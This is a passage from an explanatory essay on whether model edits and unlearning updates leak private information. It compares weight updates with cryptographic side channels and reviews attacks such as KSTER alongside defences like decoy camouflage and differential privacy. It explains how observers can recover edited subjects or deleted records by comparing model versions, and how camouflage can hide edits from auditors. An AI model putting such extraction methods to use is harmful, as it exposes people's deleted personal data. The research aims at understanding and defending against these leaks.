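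Published unlearning audits are hard to compare because each research team chooses its own records, number of practice models and measure of success. Hayes and colleagues based their U-LiRA experiments on 256 trained models, while *Attribute-to-Delete* used 50 and varied the size of the forget set. Some papers report average accuracy, and others report the detection rate at a low false-alarm rate. Researchers have also not agreed on the score at which an unlearning method fails.

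Goodwill and colleagues fixed most of the equivalent choices for AES. They specified the key and the messages, set a minimum of 5,000 encryptions and three hours of data collection, and gave a threshold and a rule for repeating the test. Two laboratories testing the same device should therefore reach the same verdict. An accepted standard for unlearning could make results comparable too. It would also stop developers from choosing favourable conditions, such as a forget set of random records. Testing on random records made SCRUB appear much safer than it was for strongly memorised ones. The concern is realistic, since Kocher reports that some device makers chose weaker laboratories because they charged less and passed more products.

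A standard would also have to specify whose privacy the audit covers. In Hayes and colleagues' experiments, one unlearning method made nearly 70% of the remaining records easier to identify as training data. An audit that tested only the deleted records would not detect this.

Cost may be the biggest obstacle for large language models. A laboratory can run the t-test on a chip in an afternoon, but the PaLM 2 experiments required 40 separately trained models and 120 unlearned ones, even though the added training set had only 1,300 examples. Hayes and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-4 once cost more than $100 million. A standard that required training dozens of practice models from scratch would be unaffordable at that price, so it could probably cover only data that the developer added in a short, late stage of training.

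## Does it matter that a weight update is deliberate?

Whether an update is deliberate doesn't change how much it reveals, but it does affect how a developer can prevent the leak. A programmer can often stop a cipher's running time from depending on the key without changing the ciphertext, but the purpose of editing a model is to change its behaviour. Anyone who can compare the model before and after the edit can therefore learn something, though possibly much less than current editing methods reveal.

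### The argument against calling it a side channel

By the usual definition, a side channel lies outside a system's specified inputs and outputs. A released model is the specified output of the process that edited it. If both are true, a weight update isn't a side channel, and an observer who studies the update is only reading what the developer published.

*A Study on Power Side Channels on Mobile Devices* (2015) reports that early research used a strict definition, under which a side-channel attack decrypted a message using information that was neither the plaintext nor the ciphertext. *Specification and Verification of Side Channel Declassification* (2009) also emphasises that these attacks exploit a cipher's implementation, not its intended function. On this view, the two snapshots of an open-weight model are like ciphertexts, because the developer released both and their difference contains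 only information already in the two files.

Many researchers now use the term "side channel" more broadly. *Systematic Classification of Side-Channel Attacks* (Spreitzer, Moonsamy and colleagues, 2016) divides smartphone leaks into unintended ones, such as power draw, and "information published on purpose". Android, for example, let apps see how much memory other apps were using and how much data they had sent and received. These figures had harmless uses, but researchers showed that either could reveal which websites a person visited.

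Spreitzer and colleagues still exclude information that an attacker can read directly from the main channel. A phone looking for Wi-Fi may broadcast the names of networks it has used before, and listening for those names is not a side-channel attack. If the same rule applies to KSTER, only part of it is a side-channel attack. The attacker infers indirectly, from the rows of an update, that the edit concerned Alice, but then asks the old model for her phone number, which is ordinary use of the model.

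The edited weights are a specified output if the system is the editing procedure, which takes in the old weights and a request and returns new weights. If the system is instead the model that answers questions, its outputs are the answers, and the weights are internal. The first description fits an open-weight release better, so the argument is correct that the developer releases the weights on purpose.

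However, the request doesn't determine most of the update. In the earlier worked example, the subject's key was (1, 2), and the edit had to change the layer's output from (1, 2) to (6, 2). ROME's update had the rows (1, 2) and (0, 0), which revealed the key. An update with the rows (5, 0) and (0, 0) would also change the output to (6, 2) and so give the new answer, but its nonzero row points in a different direction from the key. It would be a worse edit, because it would change the output for a subject with the key (2, −1) from (2, −1) to (12, −1), while ROME's update leaves that output unchanged. The key appears in the rows because of how ROME makes the edit, much as a cipher's running time depends on how it was programmed.

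A deliberate weight update can carry incidental information. The developer means to change the model's answer and publish the result, but not to disclose whom the edit concerned. Sun and colleagues make the same distinction when they write that the updates "inadvertently serve as a side channel".

The reply doesn't settle which name is best. Many published documents reveal more than their authors intended, and "side channel" would lose most of its meaning if it covered all of them. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) reserves the term for observations that nobody intended to provide, but it begins with the broader question of how much an observation reveals about a quantity it depends on. That question also covers published statistics, and its answer doesn't depend on what the publisher intended.

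### Lampson's bill

Computer scientists have distinguished between deliberate and incidental channels for over fifty years. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. The customer wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to its owner. Lampson listed ways in which it might do so and sorted them into three categories:

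- Storage channels, such as a file that the program writes and its owner reads later.
- Legitimate channels, which the program needs for its normal business, such as the bill for its services.
- Covert channels, which are "not intended for information transfer at all". A program could, for instance, vary how heavily it uses the computer while another program watches how the system's performance changes.

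The bill is the closest match to a weight update. The customer can't block it because the owner has to receive it, but a dishonest program could encode confidential data in the amount. Lampson estimated that even a suitably restricted bill would leak a few bits or tens of bits.

Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, list power draw as a covert channel and describe legitimate channels as "declared outputs", a description that fits a published model. Lampson's scheme therefore allows for the developer releasing the weights on purpose, but this doesn't make them safe. Lampson regarded the bill for a service, also a legitimate channel, as a leak that a secure system had to control.

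The comparison is imperfect because Lampson's program hides data in the bill on purpose, while a developer who edits a model isn't trying to send a message. But information can also leak unintentionally. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes a covert channel as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, and adds that attackers can exploit some kinds without planting a program.

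Weight updates also differ in which channel is hard to close. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner argued in 1975 that a system could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels would slow it down unreasonably. With weight updates, the legitimate channel is the difficult one. A bill only has to convey a sum of money, so a strict format doesn't interfere with its purpose. A weight update contains far more information, including, in ROME's case, a slightly distorted copy of the subject's key.

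Lampson's solution was to let the customer determine everything that enters the channel. If the vendor publishes its prices, the customer can calculate the bill in advance, and the program cannot encode anything in it. Retraining from scratch gives the new model a similar property, because someone who never had Alice's record could have done the same training. The old model lacks this property because it was trained on her record.

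### Micali and Reyzin's five axioms

Micali and Reyzin built their theory of physical leaks on five informal axioms. Proofs that rely on an axiom may not apply where it is false, so checking each axiom against weight updates helps to show how much of the theory could cover them.

Under the axiom that "only computation leaks information," a device may leak data while it is working on them, but stored data are safe as long as nothing uses them. The axiom is false for published weights, which an observer can read without running the model. KSTER does run the old model, but on the attacker's own computer. Alwen, Dodis and Wichs, in *Leakage Resilience and the Bounded Retrieval Model*, consider the axiom reasonable for attacks that measure power or radiation, but not for attacks that read a computer's memory or for almost all malicious software.

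**The same computation leaks different information on different computers.** To carry out a template attack on a smart card, an attacker needs a very similar card to practise on. Analysing weights mostly doesn't depend on the hardware, because every copy of a file contains the same numbers. The processor that computed the update may have affected the rounding, but those differences are tiny. Some side-channel attacks are also independent of the hardware. Spreitzer and colleagues include one on programs that hide a key within their own code. The attacker runs the program and records its intermediate values and memory accesses, then analyses them much like power traces, but without any measurement noise.

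**The leak depends on what the attacker measures.** An attacker can't measure everything about a chip at once and has to decide what to record. Someone with two weight files has every number and can try one analysis after another. The choice still matters for a hosted model, because an observer who didn't ask about Alice before the deletion can't go back and ask the old version.

**Leakage is local.** What a device leaks depends on its state at the time, and information that nobody measures is lost. An attacker who arrives on Tuesday can't measure the power that a chip drew on Monday. But snapshots of a model's weights persist, so an observer can apply a new method to an edit published years ago. The axiom still holds for the editing process. The snapshots from before and after the edit don't contain the intermediate calculations, so those are lost unless someone saved them.

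Some recognised side channels also persist. Spreitzer and colleagues count as one the oily smudges that fingers leave on a touchscreen, which can reveal the phone's unlock pattern. The smudges usually remain after the owner pockets the phone or even cleans it.

**The leaked information is efficiently computable from the device's internal state.** A physical leak therefore can't give the attacker the answer to a hard problem that the device hasn't solved. This property also holds for weight updates, since computing the difference between two snapshots takes one subtraction per weight. Interpreting the difference may take much longer, particularly if the list of candidates is long.

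The axioms about computation and locality both fail for published weights. If they held, a developer could keep secrets in storage or wait for a leak to disappear. A proof that depends on either axiom offers no protection once both snapshots are public.

### What an effective edit has to reveal

Constant-time code computes the same function as the code it replaces, but its running time doesn't depend on the secret. The ciphertext is the useful output and the timing is not, so a programmer can remove one and keep the other. With an edit, the useful output is the change itself. If q is the question about Alice, the edit succeeds only if

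f_new(q) ≠ f_old(q)

where f_old and f_new are the answers before and after. Anyone who puts q to both versions can see that the answer changed, whichever method the developer used.

This guarantees only a small leak. The observer has to think of the right question, and the changed answer may be a side effect of an edit to a similar subject.

The weights don't have to reveal the subject as clearly as ROME's do. To produce the new output, an update must satisfy ΔW k = r, where k is the subject's key and r is the required change. In a matrix with 4,096 columns, this places one condition on the 4,096 numbers in each row, which leaves 4,095 of them free. ROME uses that freedom to protect other facts, but a developer could accept some loss of precision to make the update less recognisable.

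A deletion may need to change even less than an edit. If the record hardly affected the original model, a model retrained without it could be almost the same. Differential privacy limits the influence of each person's data on a trained model. For models trained this way, Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022) prove in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* that a company can satisfy their definition of deletion by discarding the data set after training and then ignoring deletion requests. The model never changes, so there is no update to compare.

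Thudi and colleagues argue that unlearning is well-defined only as a procedure, and reject definitions that allow a company to do nothing. Cohen and colleagues reply that nothing needs removing if one person had almost no influence on the result. This is convincing for a single request, but the guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of people who leave. If everybody asked for deletion, the company could keep a useful model even though nobody whose data trained it was still willing to contribute. Cohen and colleagues also think that differential privacy shouldn't protect a company that collected its data without proper consent.

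### Three kinds of release

When a company hosts a model and keeps the weights secret, outsiders never receive the update. They can compare the model's answers from before and after a change, as Gao and colleagues assume in their definition of deletion reconstruction. But those answers are the service's specified output, so under the strict definition comparing them isn't a side-channel attack, even if it reveals whose record the company deleted. Learning the same thing from the server's power draw would be using a side channel in the traditional sense.

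Two public versions of an edited model are harder to classify as a side channel or not. Both files are specified outputs, and changing the model's answer is part of the edit's purpose. But the rows of the update also contain the subject's key, which comes from the editing method and isn't necessary for the new answer. The term "side channel" fits this case reasonably well if it covers information published on purpose, as it does for Spreitzer and colleagues.

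The term fits full retraining least well. The developer doesn't use an editing formula that could leave a key in the weights, and the new model is exactly what the definition of unlearning requires. Comparing the old and new models can still help an attacker extract the deleted text, as Wu and colleagues found. A more careful implementation wouldn't prevent this, because the signal comes from the difference between a model that learned the text and one that didn't.

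The better a method meets the standard for deletion, the less its leak resembles an implementation flaw, but that distinction doesn't help the person whose data the company deleted.

### Cryptography with leaky memory

Cryptographers have also studied leaks from stored data. In *Lest We Remember*, Halderman, Schoen and colleagues showed that ordinary memory chips keep their contents for several seconds after losing power, even at room temperature and after removal from the computer. An attacker with physical access can therefore copy encryption keys from a machine that somebody has just switched off.

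Akavia, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, in *Simultaneous Hardcore Bits and Cryptography Against Memory Attacks*, call this a side-channel attack even though it contradicts the axiom that only computation leaks. In their model, the attacker may choose any function of the secret key and learn its value, up to a fixed number of bits. That limit must be shorter than the key, or the attacker could learn the whole key. They prove that certain encryption schemes remain secure even if a large part of the key leaks.

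A published snapshot corresponds to that hopeless case, because the observer receives every weight. A limit on leakage would make more sense for a hosted model whose weights an intruder is trying to copy. Alwen and colleagues describe a related approach for computers infected with malware. If the malware can send out only a certain number of gigabytes unnoticed, the designer can make the key larger than that, while letting honest users read only a small part of it at a time.

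Large models have enormous weight files, but this doesn't protect the small secrets inside them. The proofs rely on the key remaining hard to guess after a leak. If a secret has H bits of unpredictability and the attacker learns ℓ bits, then

remaining unpredictability ≥ H − ℓ

on average. A random key of 1,000 bits still has at least 600 after a leak of 400. A ten-digit phone number has at most about 33 bits, so a leak of 34 bits could contain all of it. An intruder who could query a stolen model once and send out the answer wouldn't need to copy the file.

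Each new release of a model gives observers more information, which resembles what cryptographers call continual leakage. *Cryptography Against Continuous Memory Attacks*, by Dodis, Haralambiev and colleagues, describes a scheme that regularly replaces the secret key with another that works with the same public key. The scheme stays secure if an attacker learns only a limited amount about each key, about half of it in one version, no matter how much leaks in total over the life of the system. An attacker who learns any one key completely can still break the scheme.

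The replacement key has to be random. *Cryptography Against Continual Memory Leakage* (Kalai and Chen, 2011) explains that if a future key were a function of the present one, an attacker could learn a few bits of it in each period and have all of it before the system started using it.

Replacing a key, like rewriting a program to run in constant time, changes nothing that users notice. Dodis and colleagues require that the public key stay the same and that outsiders need not know when a replacement occurs. A weight edit can't meet the equivalent requirement, because it is meant to change the answer users get.

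### History-independent data structures

Research on recovering the history of stored data offers a closer precedent. Older versions of Microsoft Word had a Fast Save feature that saved time by appending a list of changes to a document instead of rewriting it. Anyone who received the file could recover earlier versions, including deleted passages. *Anti-Persistence on Persistent Storage* (Bender, Berry and colleagues, 2016) reports that 10% to 30% of Word documents online contained such data.

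Databases can have a similar problem. Many programs keep records in a hash table, which computes a number called a hash value from each item to decide where to store it. When the program deletes an item, it often leaves a marker called a tombstone so that later searches still work. Cohen and colleagues point out that the tombstone reveals both the deletion and the deleted item's hash value.

A history-independent data structure avoids this. Its representation in memory reveals its current contents but nothing else about the operations that produced them. Daniele Micciancio introduced the idea in 1997, and Moni Naor and Vanessa Teague gave it two standard definitions in 2001. In the weaker one, any two sequences of operations that lead to the same contents must also lead to the same probability distribution over memory states:

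contents(σ) = contents(σ′) implies memory(σ) ~ memory(σ′)

Here σ and σ′ are the sequences, and ~ means "has the same distribution as". This definition protects against an observer who sees the memory once. The stronger definition requires the same for operations that begin from any given memory state, and also protects against an observer who looks several times. An alphabetical list meets both definitions, because its arrangement depends only on the names in it.

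Cohen and colleagues show that this is essentially the definition of exact unlearning, with the training data as the contents and the model as the representation. An edited model can fail this test. Youssef and colleagues found unusually prominent answers in single snapshots of edited models, and from these an observer without the old model can tell that somebody overwrote a fact.

Even a data structure that meets the stronger definition doesn't hide a deletion from someone who sees its contents before and after. Suppose a list contains Alice, Bob and Carol on Monday, and only Bob and Carol on Tuesday. The list can be perfectly history-independent, but anyone who reads it on both days knows that Alice was removed. The definition only requires hiding what an observer couldn't learn from the contents, so comparing two models may still reveal how their training sets differ, even after exact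 retraining.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what deletion is supposed to achieve. A stricter definition by Garg and colleagues, which Cohen and colleagues call deletion-as-confidentiality, requires that other people be unable to tell whether Alice asked for deletion or never used the service. A public message board can't meet this definition, because other users may read her posts before she removes them.

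Cohen and colleagues propose deletion-as-control instead. After deletion, the company's stored data and future behaviour must not depend on Alice's data, except through effects that her data have already had on other people. If Bob copied her post, the company may keep Bob's copy. An old model on somebody else's computer is similarly outside the company's control, so the company could delete Alice's record properly even though an observer with the old model could still recover it. Under the confidentiality definition, a company that published a model revealing her record would have failed before she requested deletion.

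### Software patches

A security patch is the most familiar example of a deliberate update that reveals what it corrects. Anyone with the old and new versions of a program can compare them to see which parts changed, which may narrow the search for the flaw from millions of instructions to a few short passages. Attackers can then exploit the flaw on computers that still run the old version.

Software patches share most of the features that make weight updates hard to classify. The company releases the patch on purpose, the patch has to change the program's behaviour, and old copies remain in circulation. The flaw was already in the old version, and the patch makes it easier to find. Security researchers usually discuss this as patch comparison or reverse engineering, and can explain it without the concept of a side channel.

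A patch is often easier to interpret than a weight update. Program instructions have defined meanings, so an analyst may see that the new version checks the length of an input and the old one didn't. The numbers in a weight update don't have defined meanings, so KSTER needs a list of candidates.

The harm from a patch usually declines as people install it, because attackers can't use the flaw against an updated computer. Installing an edited model doesn't protect Alice in the same way. An observer needs only one old copy to recover her phone number, and the number stays useful until Alice changes it.

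## Do the defences of cryptographic hardware work for weight updates?

The defences of cryptographic hardware mostly don't work for weight updates, because they hide a secret without changing the device's output, whereas an edit or deletion is meant to change the model. A developer can disguise an edit by mixing in unrelated subjects, and differential privacy can limit what a comparison of two versions reveals, but both tend to make the model less accurate. Once both versions of the weights are public, the developer can't take back the information they contain.

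### Constant-time code and added noise

Constant-time code performs the same operations in the same time, whatever the secret is. A constant-time version of the exponentiation that Kocher attacked multiplies even when a key bit is 0, then discards the result. If half the bits are 0, this adds about a third to the work without changing the final answer.

The equivalent for a weight update would be one that looks the same whichever subject or record it concerns. A company can fully achieve this only by never changing the model, which is defensible if it trained the model with differential privacy. It could partly achieve this by releasing a retrained model every month, whether or not anyone had requested a deletion. The release would then not reveal that there had been a request, but observers could still compare the old and new models. There appear to be no published tests of such a schedule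 as a defence.

Chip designers also add noise, for example with random delays or circuits that draw power at random. The leak remains, but with ten times as much noise, the attacker needs about a hundred times as many traces.

An attacker who compares two snapshots has only one difference to work with, so they can't average the noise away as they could by measuring a chip repeatedly. But random noise spreads over every direction, while a rank-one edit is concentrated in one. In a matrix with 4,096 columns, only about 1/64 of the noise's total size falls along any one direction (64 is the square root of 4,096). The noise would therefore have to be about 64 times as large as the edit to match it in the edit's direction, and could do far more damage to the model than the edit did. The developer would also have to add new noise to the second version, because subtracting one version from the other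 cancels any noise they share.

### Blinding, masking and key refreshing

With blinding, a device disguises its input, does the secret calculation on the disguised number, and then removes the disguise. Kocher recommended this in his 1996 paper on timing attacks. Consider a toy version of RSA with public numbers n = 33 and e = 3 and secret exponent 7. To compute 2⁷ mod 33, the device picks a random number, say 5, and multiplies the message 2 by 5³, which gives 19 mod 33. It then computes 19⁷ mod 33 = 13. Dividing by 5 mod 33 gives 29, because 29 × 5 leaves a remainder of 13, and 29 equals 2⁷ mod 33. An attacker who knows that the message was 2 can't predict the intermediate values without knowing the 5, so they can't test guesses about the key.

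A developer can disguise weights in a similar way. The two matrices of a feed-forward layer turn an input x into W₂ f(W₁x), where f acts on each internal unit separately. If P is a matrix that reorders the units, then

(W₂Pᵀ) f(PW₁x) = W₂ f(W₁x)

Reordering a layer's units doesn't change its outputs, but subtracting the old weights from the new ones no longer isolates the change. The same happened in the backdoor tests by Petrowitsch and colleagues, though those evaluated detection methods, not a privacy defence. Reordering probably offers weak protection, because each unit keeps its own weights and an observer may be able to recognise it by them. An observer can also still compare the old and new models' answers, which reordering doesn't affect.

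Masking splits a secret value into random shares that the device processes separately. To mask the key byte 103, a device could choose the random number 178 and store 178 and 103 ⊕ 178 = 213. Each share on its own is random, so the power draw from handling one share reveals nothing about the key. The attacker has to combine the signals from both shares, and in a noisy device this becomes much harder with every additional share.

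Two published versions of a model can act like two shares, except that the attacker has both. In *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, Cohen and colleagues give an artificial example in which an algorithm first publishes a random string of bits, z, unrelated to the data. When asked to delete a record x, it publishes z ⊕ x. If z is 1011 and x is 0110, the second release is 1101. Each release is random on its own, so a privacy test that examined them one at a time would find nothing wrong. But combining them gives 1011 ⊕ 1101 = 0110, the deleted record.

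Masking would protect a weight update only if no observer could obtain all the shares. A company could divide a hosted model's weights between servers run by different organisations, and researchers have built systems that run neural networks this way. This would protect the weights, but observers could still see how the update changed the model's answers. It would not work for an open-weight model, because its users need the complete weights.

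Key refreshing, the regular replacement of a key, has no equivalent for most personal data, because a developer can't replace Alice's medical history. But if the model memorised a password or cryptographic key, the owner can cancel it and create a new one, which makes the old value useless to anyone who extracts it from an old snapshot.

### Hiding an edit among decoys

Sun and colleagues designed a defence against their own attack, KSTER, which identifies edited subjects because their key vectors span the rows of the corrected update. Their defence, subspace camouflage, mixes each edited subject's key with that of a decoy, a real but unrelated subject. For a single edit the mixed key is

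k̃ = k + α (‖k‖ / ‖d‖) d

where k is the true subject's key, d is the decoy's, and α is the strength of the camouflage. The editor then uses the mixed key to set the direction of the update's rows, but scales the update so that the true subject still gets exactly the intended output:

ΔW = r (C⁻¹k̃)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k̃)ᵀ k)

Sun and colleagues chose decoys over random noise because a decoy's key belongs to a real name, which competes with the true subject in the attacker's ranking.

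The earlier worked example shows how this changes the decoy's output. With C as the identity matrix, the subject's key and the nonzero row of ROME's update were both (1, 2), and the edit had to raise the first entry of the output by 5. Suppose the decoy's key is (2, −1). At strength 1, the mixed key and the new nonzero row are both (3, 1). The first entry of the true subject's output still rises by 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. But the first entry of the decoy's output, which ROME's update did not change, now rises by 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5, taking the output from (2, −1) to (7, −1). At strength 3, the row becomes (7, −1) and the first entry of the decoy's output rises by 15.

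Sun and colleagues tested the defence on the eight-billion-weight Llama 3, mostly with batches of 100 edits. The attacker ranked a pool of 2,000 subjects. A perfect attack places the true subjects 1st to 100th, an average rank of 50.5, while a random ordering gives an average of about 1,000. The table shows results on CounterFact. Efficacy is the share of edits for which the model produces exactly the new answer, and the last column for each method gives the share of correct answers about the decoys.

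| Strength α | MEMIT: average rank | MEMIT: efficacy | MEMIT: decoy facts correct | AlphaEdit: average rank | AlphaEdit: efficacy | AlphaEdit: decoy facts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.8 | 95% | 51% | 50.8 | 94% | 52% |
| 1 | 148.6 | 98% | 51% | 150.3 | 99% | 51% |
| 3 | 206.5 | 96% | 43% | 234.9 | 100% | 42% |
| 5 | 394.1 | 96% | 36% | 398.9 | 100% | 22% |
| 7 | 634.4 | 91% | 23% | 614.0 | 46% | 13% |

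At strength 5 the camouflage moved the true subjects far down the list without making the edits less effective, but their average rank was still in the top fifth, whereas chance would put it near the middle. At strength 1 the average ranks are close to 150.5, which is what they would be if the 100 decoys took the first 100 places and the true subjects took the next 100. Some individual subjects may also have stayed near the top, which an average would not show.

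Much of the harm is to the model's accuracy about the decoys. At strength 5, its correct answers about them fell from 51% to 36% with MEMIT and from 52% to 22% with AlphaEdit. If the decoys are people, the company protects Alice by making its model more often wrong about someone else.

The defence was less effective in other settings. On zsRE, camouflage of strength 2 raised the average rank for MEMIT from 47 to 157. Doubling the strength raised it only to 176, and efficacy fell to 59%. For single edits with ROME, even strength 9 moved the true subject only from first place to about 17th on CounterFact and 30th on zsRE, and an attacker could check 30 names by hand.

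Camouflage did work well against the attacker who sees only the models' outputs. At strength 5, this attacker's recall on CounterFact fell from 66% to 3%, presumably because the decoys' answers changed at least as much as the true subjects' answers.

Sun and colleagues also prove that a camouflaged update is identical to an ordinary edit with the mixed keys and suitably chosen residuals. Someone who knows only the update therefore can't tell whether the developer used camouflage, or learn more about the true keys than the mixed keys reveal. But the proof puts no limit on how much the mixed keys reveal, and the ranks at low strength suggest they can reveal a lot. The proof also doesn't cover an observer who asks both models questions.

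The inventors of the defence ran all these tests, using one model and their own attacks. There appear to be no independent tests. Sun and colleagues also leave open how a model would hold up after many rounds of camouflaged edits.

### Differential privacy and certified removal

Differential privacy and certified removal both use the earlier formula for approximate unlearning, with δ set to zero. For two models, A and B, and every set S of possible models, Pr[A ∈ S] and Pr[B ∈ S] may differ by a factor of at most e^ε. In differential privacy, A is a model trained with Alice's record and B is one trained without it. In certified removal, A is a model from which the developer has removed her record and B is one retrained without it.

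*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein et al., 2019) introduced certified removal and the quick correction for linear models described earlier. The correction uses the gradient and curvature of the loss to move the weights, in one step, close to where retraining would have put them. But an observer may still be able to tell from these weights that a deleted record was used in training. Suppose a model has a separate weight for every record, and the weight is exactly zero if the record was never in the training data. Reducing Alice's weight from 5 to 0.001 brings the model very near to a retrained one, but anyone who sees the 0.001 can tell that the developer once trained on her record.

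Guo and colleagues hide such remnants by adding a random term to the loss during the original training. The final weights then vary by chance, and if this variation is large enough compared with the remaining error, an observer can't tell the corrected model from a retrained one. This works like the noise added in cryptographic hardware, and the developer has to plan it before anyone asks for a deletion.

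Guo and colleagues say that certified removal guarantees that an attacker can't extract information about removed data. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025), which allows the guarantee to fail for a small share of possible data sets, also starts from the principle that no information about the removed data should be recoverable from the unlearning algorithm. The formula supports this for an observer who has only the new model, but it doesn't include the model from before the deletion, so it can't limit what someone learns from having both models.

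Nearest-neighbour classifiers illustrate the gap. They store all their training examples and give a new input the label of the most similar one. Guo and colleagues point out that erasing an example removes it perfectly, with ε = 0. Yet Gao and colleagues showed that, for randomly generated examples, an attacker who queries the classifier before and after the deletion can recover nearly all of the erased example's features. The one-step correction is exact for linear regression, so ε is again zero, but in the earlier example the difference between the two versions of the model revealed the deleted employee's years of service.

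Differential privacy protects against this comparison because it also limits how much the old model depends on Alice. Suppose an observer has both versions and knows that the company deleted either Alice's record or Bob's, with equal probability, and retrained with new random choices. Removing one record changes the probability of producing any given model by at most a factor of e^ε, so the probabilities without Alice and without Bob differ by at most a factor of e^(2ε). With ε = 0.1 this factor is about 1.22, and the observer can guess correctly at most 55% of the time. With ε = 5 it is about 22,000, which gives practically no protection.

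Gao and colleagues confirm that differential privacy with strong enough settings would prevent all their attacks. However, Guo and colleagues note that most differentially private models lose a lot of accuracy even when ε is large. The protection also weakens with every new version of the model, because each one gives the observer a little more information.

### Definitions of deletion that count the old version

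Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, give the precise version of the confidentiality definition mentioned earlier, which compares two imagined worlds. In the real world, Alice gives a company her data and later asks for its deletion. In the ideal world, she never contacts the company. The definition requires that

(state_real, view_real) ≈ (state_ideal, view_ideal)

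The state is what the company's memory holds after the deletion. The view contains everything other people have received from the company, including before the deletion, so it includes the old model.

This makes the definition much stricter than a comparison with retraining. Garg and colleagues explain that a company can't give a user's data to outsiders, because it could no longer ensure that every copy was deleted. They also offer a weaker version for companies that share data but pass on deletion requests. As with deletion-as-control, a company that used differential privacy can comply without changing its model, as long as not too many people ask for deletion.

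The definition also covers accidental traces in storage. If a server stores files side by side, erasing one can leave a gap that reveals the file's size and perhaps its owner. Dependencies between records can be harder to trace. In one example, a company gives a user a secret pseudonym, and the user opens a second account under it. If the user deletes only the first account, the second still contains information about their real identity. Garg and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring users to delete everything they sent.

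Gao and colleagues propose a weaker definition for hosted models. If Alice submits two records and later deletes one, other people may learn that she deleted something, but they mustn't be able to work out which record by querying the model. This is closer to what someone making an ordinary deletion request might expect, though it would still rule out a service that publishes an exact total.

Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, argue that deletion and privacy are separate requirements. Their definition of deletion has no privacy condition. A company can meet it with history-independent data structures and then add whatever privacy standard suits its service. Meeting this definition alone wouldn't protect Alice from an observer who kept the old model.

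### Protecting the people who stay

A definition that treats retraining as ideal can also fail to protect people who never asked for deletion. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a service that publishes a median. Suppose five employees earn 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 thousand dollars, so the median is 50. If the highest earner asks for deletion, four records remain, and the service publishes the lower of the two middle values, which is 40. This reveals a colleague's salary even though the retraining was perfect.

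The exact median reveals somebody's salary even before a deletion, so the leak could come from the statistic rather than from the deletion. Cohen and colleagues therefore constructed a task that an algorithm can carry out once with strong privacy. The data consist of ordinary records and blank ones that the attacker contributed. The algorithm uses the approximate number of blanks to choose a batch of questions about the ordinary records, then publishes noisy answers to them. A single batch of answers reveals little about anyone. But as the attacker deletes blanks, the retrained algorithm answers the next batch, and eventually the attacker has enough answers to reconstruct almost every ordinary record.

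The deletion requests give this attacker the repeated measurements that a single weight update lacks. The attacker can combine the releases, so adding noise to each one separately isn't enough. A developer could apply differential privacy to the whole series of releases, but for some problems this requires much more noise than protecting one release.

Cohen and colleagues propose a different standard, which protects only the people who stay. Someone with the first release and the deleted records must be able to simulate all the later releases without access to the remaining data. Suppose a company's salaries add up to 210,000 dollars, and it publishes a noisy total of 213,400. An employee who earns 50,000 asks for deletion, and the company publishes 163,400. Anyone who knew the first total and the deleted salary could have calculated this, so the second total reveals nothing new about the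 other employees.

Subtracting one total from the other reveals the deleted salary, because both contain the same noise, which cancels. Cohen and colleagues accept this because, they argue, Alice may choose to delete her data despite the risk to herself, whereas her co-workers had no say. They also object that the stricter definitions, including the one by Garg and colleagues, prohibit useful services such as exact totals. But their own standard doesn't protect Alice against somebody who has both versions.

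### Withholding versions, batching changes and restricting outputs

A company that hosts its model can take the simpler precaution of keeping old snapshots private or destroying them. Destroying them also protects against the dishonest engineer or auditor in *TRACE*, but the company then can't return to the old version if an update goes wrong. It also has no effect on answers that users saved before the change.

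Batching means making many changes at once so that each is harder to pick out. Guo and colleagues' method can remove a batch of records in one step, which also saves computation. For model edits, batching made subjects harder to identify from outputs alone, but an observer with the weights could still identify nearly all of them. Waiting to fill a batch also keeps people's data in the model for longer.

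The company can also return less information with each answer. Gao and colleagues note that returning only the predicted label, without probabilities, stopped the attack in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, but that this doesn't prove it would stop other attacks. Wang and colleagues, in *CRFU*, cite a later attack by Lu and colleagues that works with only the labels.

*CRFU* proposes a model with two parts. The first compresses each input into a short code, keeping as little information as possible beyond what the second part needs to choose a label. Unlearning then removes more information about the deleted examples from this code. On handwritten digits, the method made reconstructions of deleted images about 200% less accurate and lowered the model's accuracy by 1.5%. The developer has to build the model this way from the start.

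Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Machine Unlearning*, instead alternate between two adjustments to an ordinary classifier. One moves it towards a model retrained on some of the remaining data. The other changes its weights until a membership inference attack's estimate for the deleted records is close to 50%. This trains the model to resist one attack, so a different attack might still succeed.

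Both methods assume that the attacker can only send queries and read the answers. Someone who has downloaded the weights can calculate the probabilities that a hosted service would withhold, as often as they like and without the developer knowing. They can also keep the old version after the developer has destroyed its own copy. A developer who wants to publish weights therefore has to reduce what the first release reveals, since most later precautions depend on controlling access to the weights.

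### Secrecy and auditing

A defence that hides an edit from attackers can also hide it from auditors. Sun and colleagues offer camouflage to developers who want to protect people's data, but they also describe KSTER as a tool regulators could use to check that an update contains only the corrections a company announced. They suggest that policymakers consider making "edit auditability" a standard requirement. If a company used camouflage to conceal a political falsehood it had written into a model, this would degrade an auditor's ranking as much as an attacker's, and the update itself wouldn't show that the company had hidden anything.

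The company could instead give the auditor a confidential list of the edited subjects, the decoys and the intended outputs. The auditor could recompute the update from this list and check that it matches the released weights. Laboratories test encryption chips in a similar way, knowing the key that outsiders shouldn't be able to recover.

A match wouldn't prove that the list was accurate. Sun and colleagues show that for almost any other set of true keys, there are residuals that produce exactly the same camouflaged update, so more than one history can fit the same weights, as with forged training logs. The auditor could compare the models' answers about the listed subjects and reject residuals that don't correspond to sensible answers, but the decoys would complicate this check because the models' answers about them change too.

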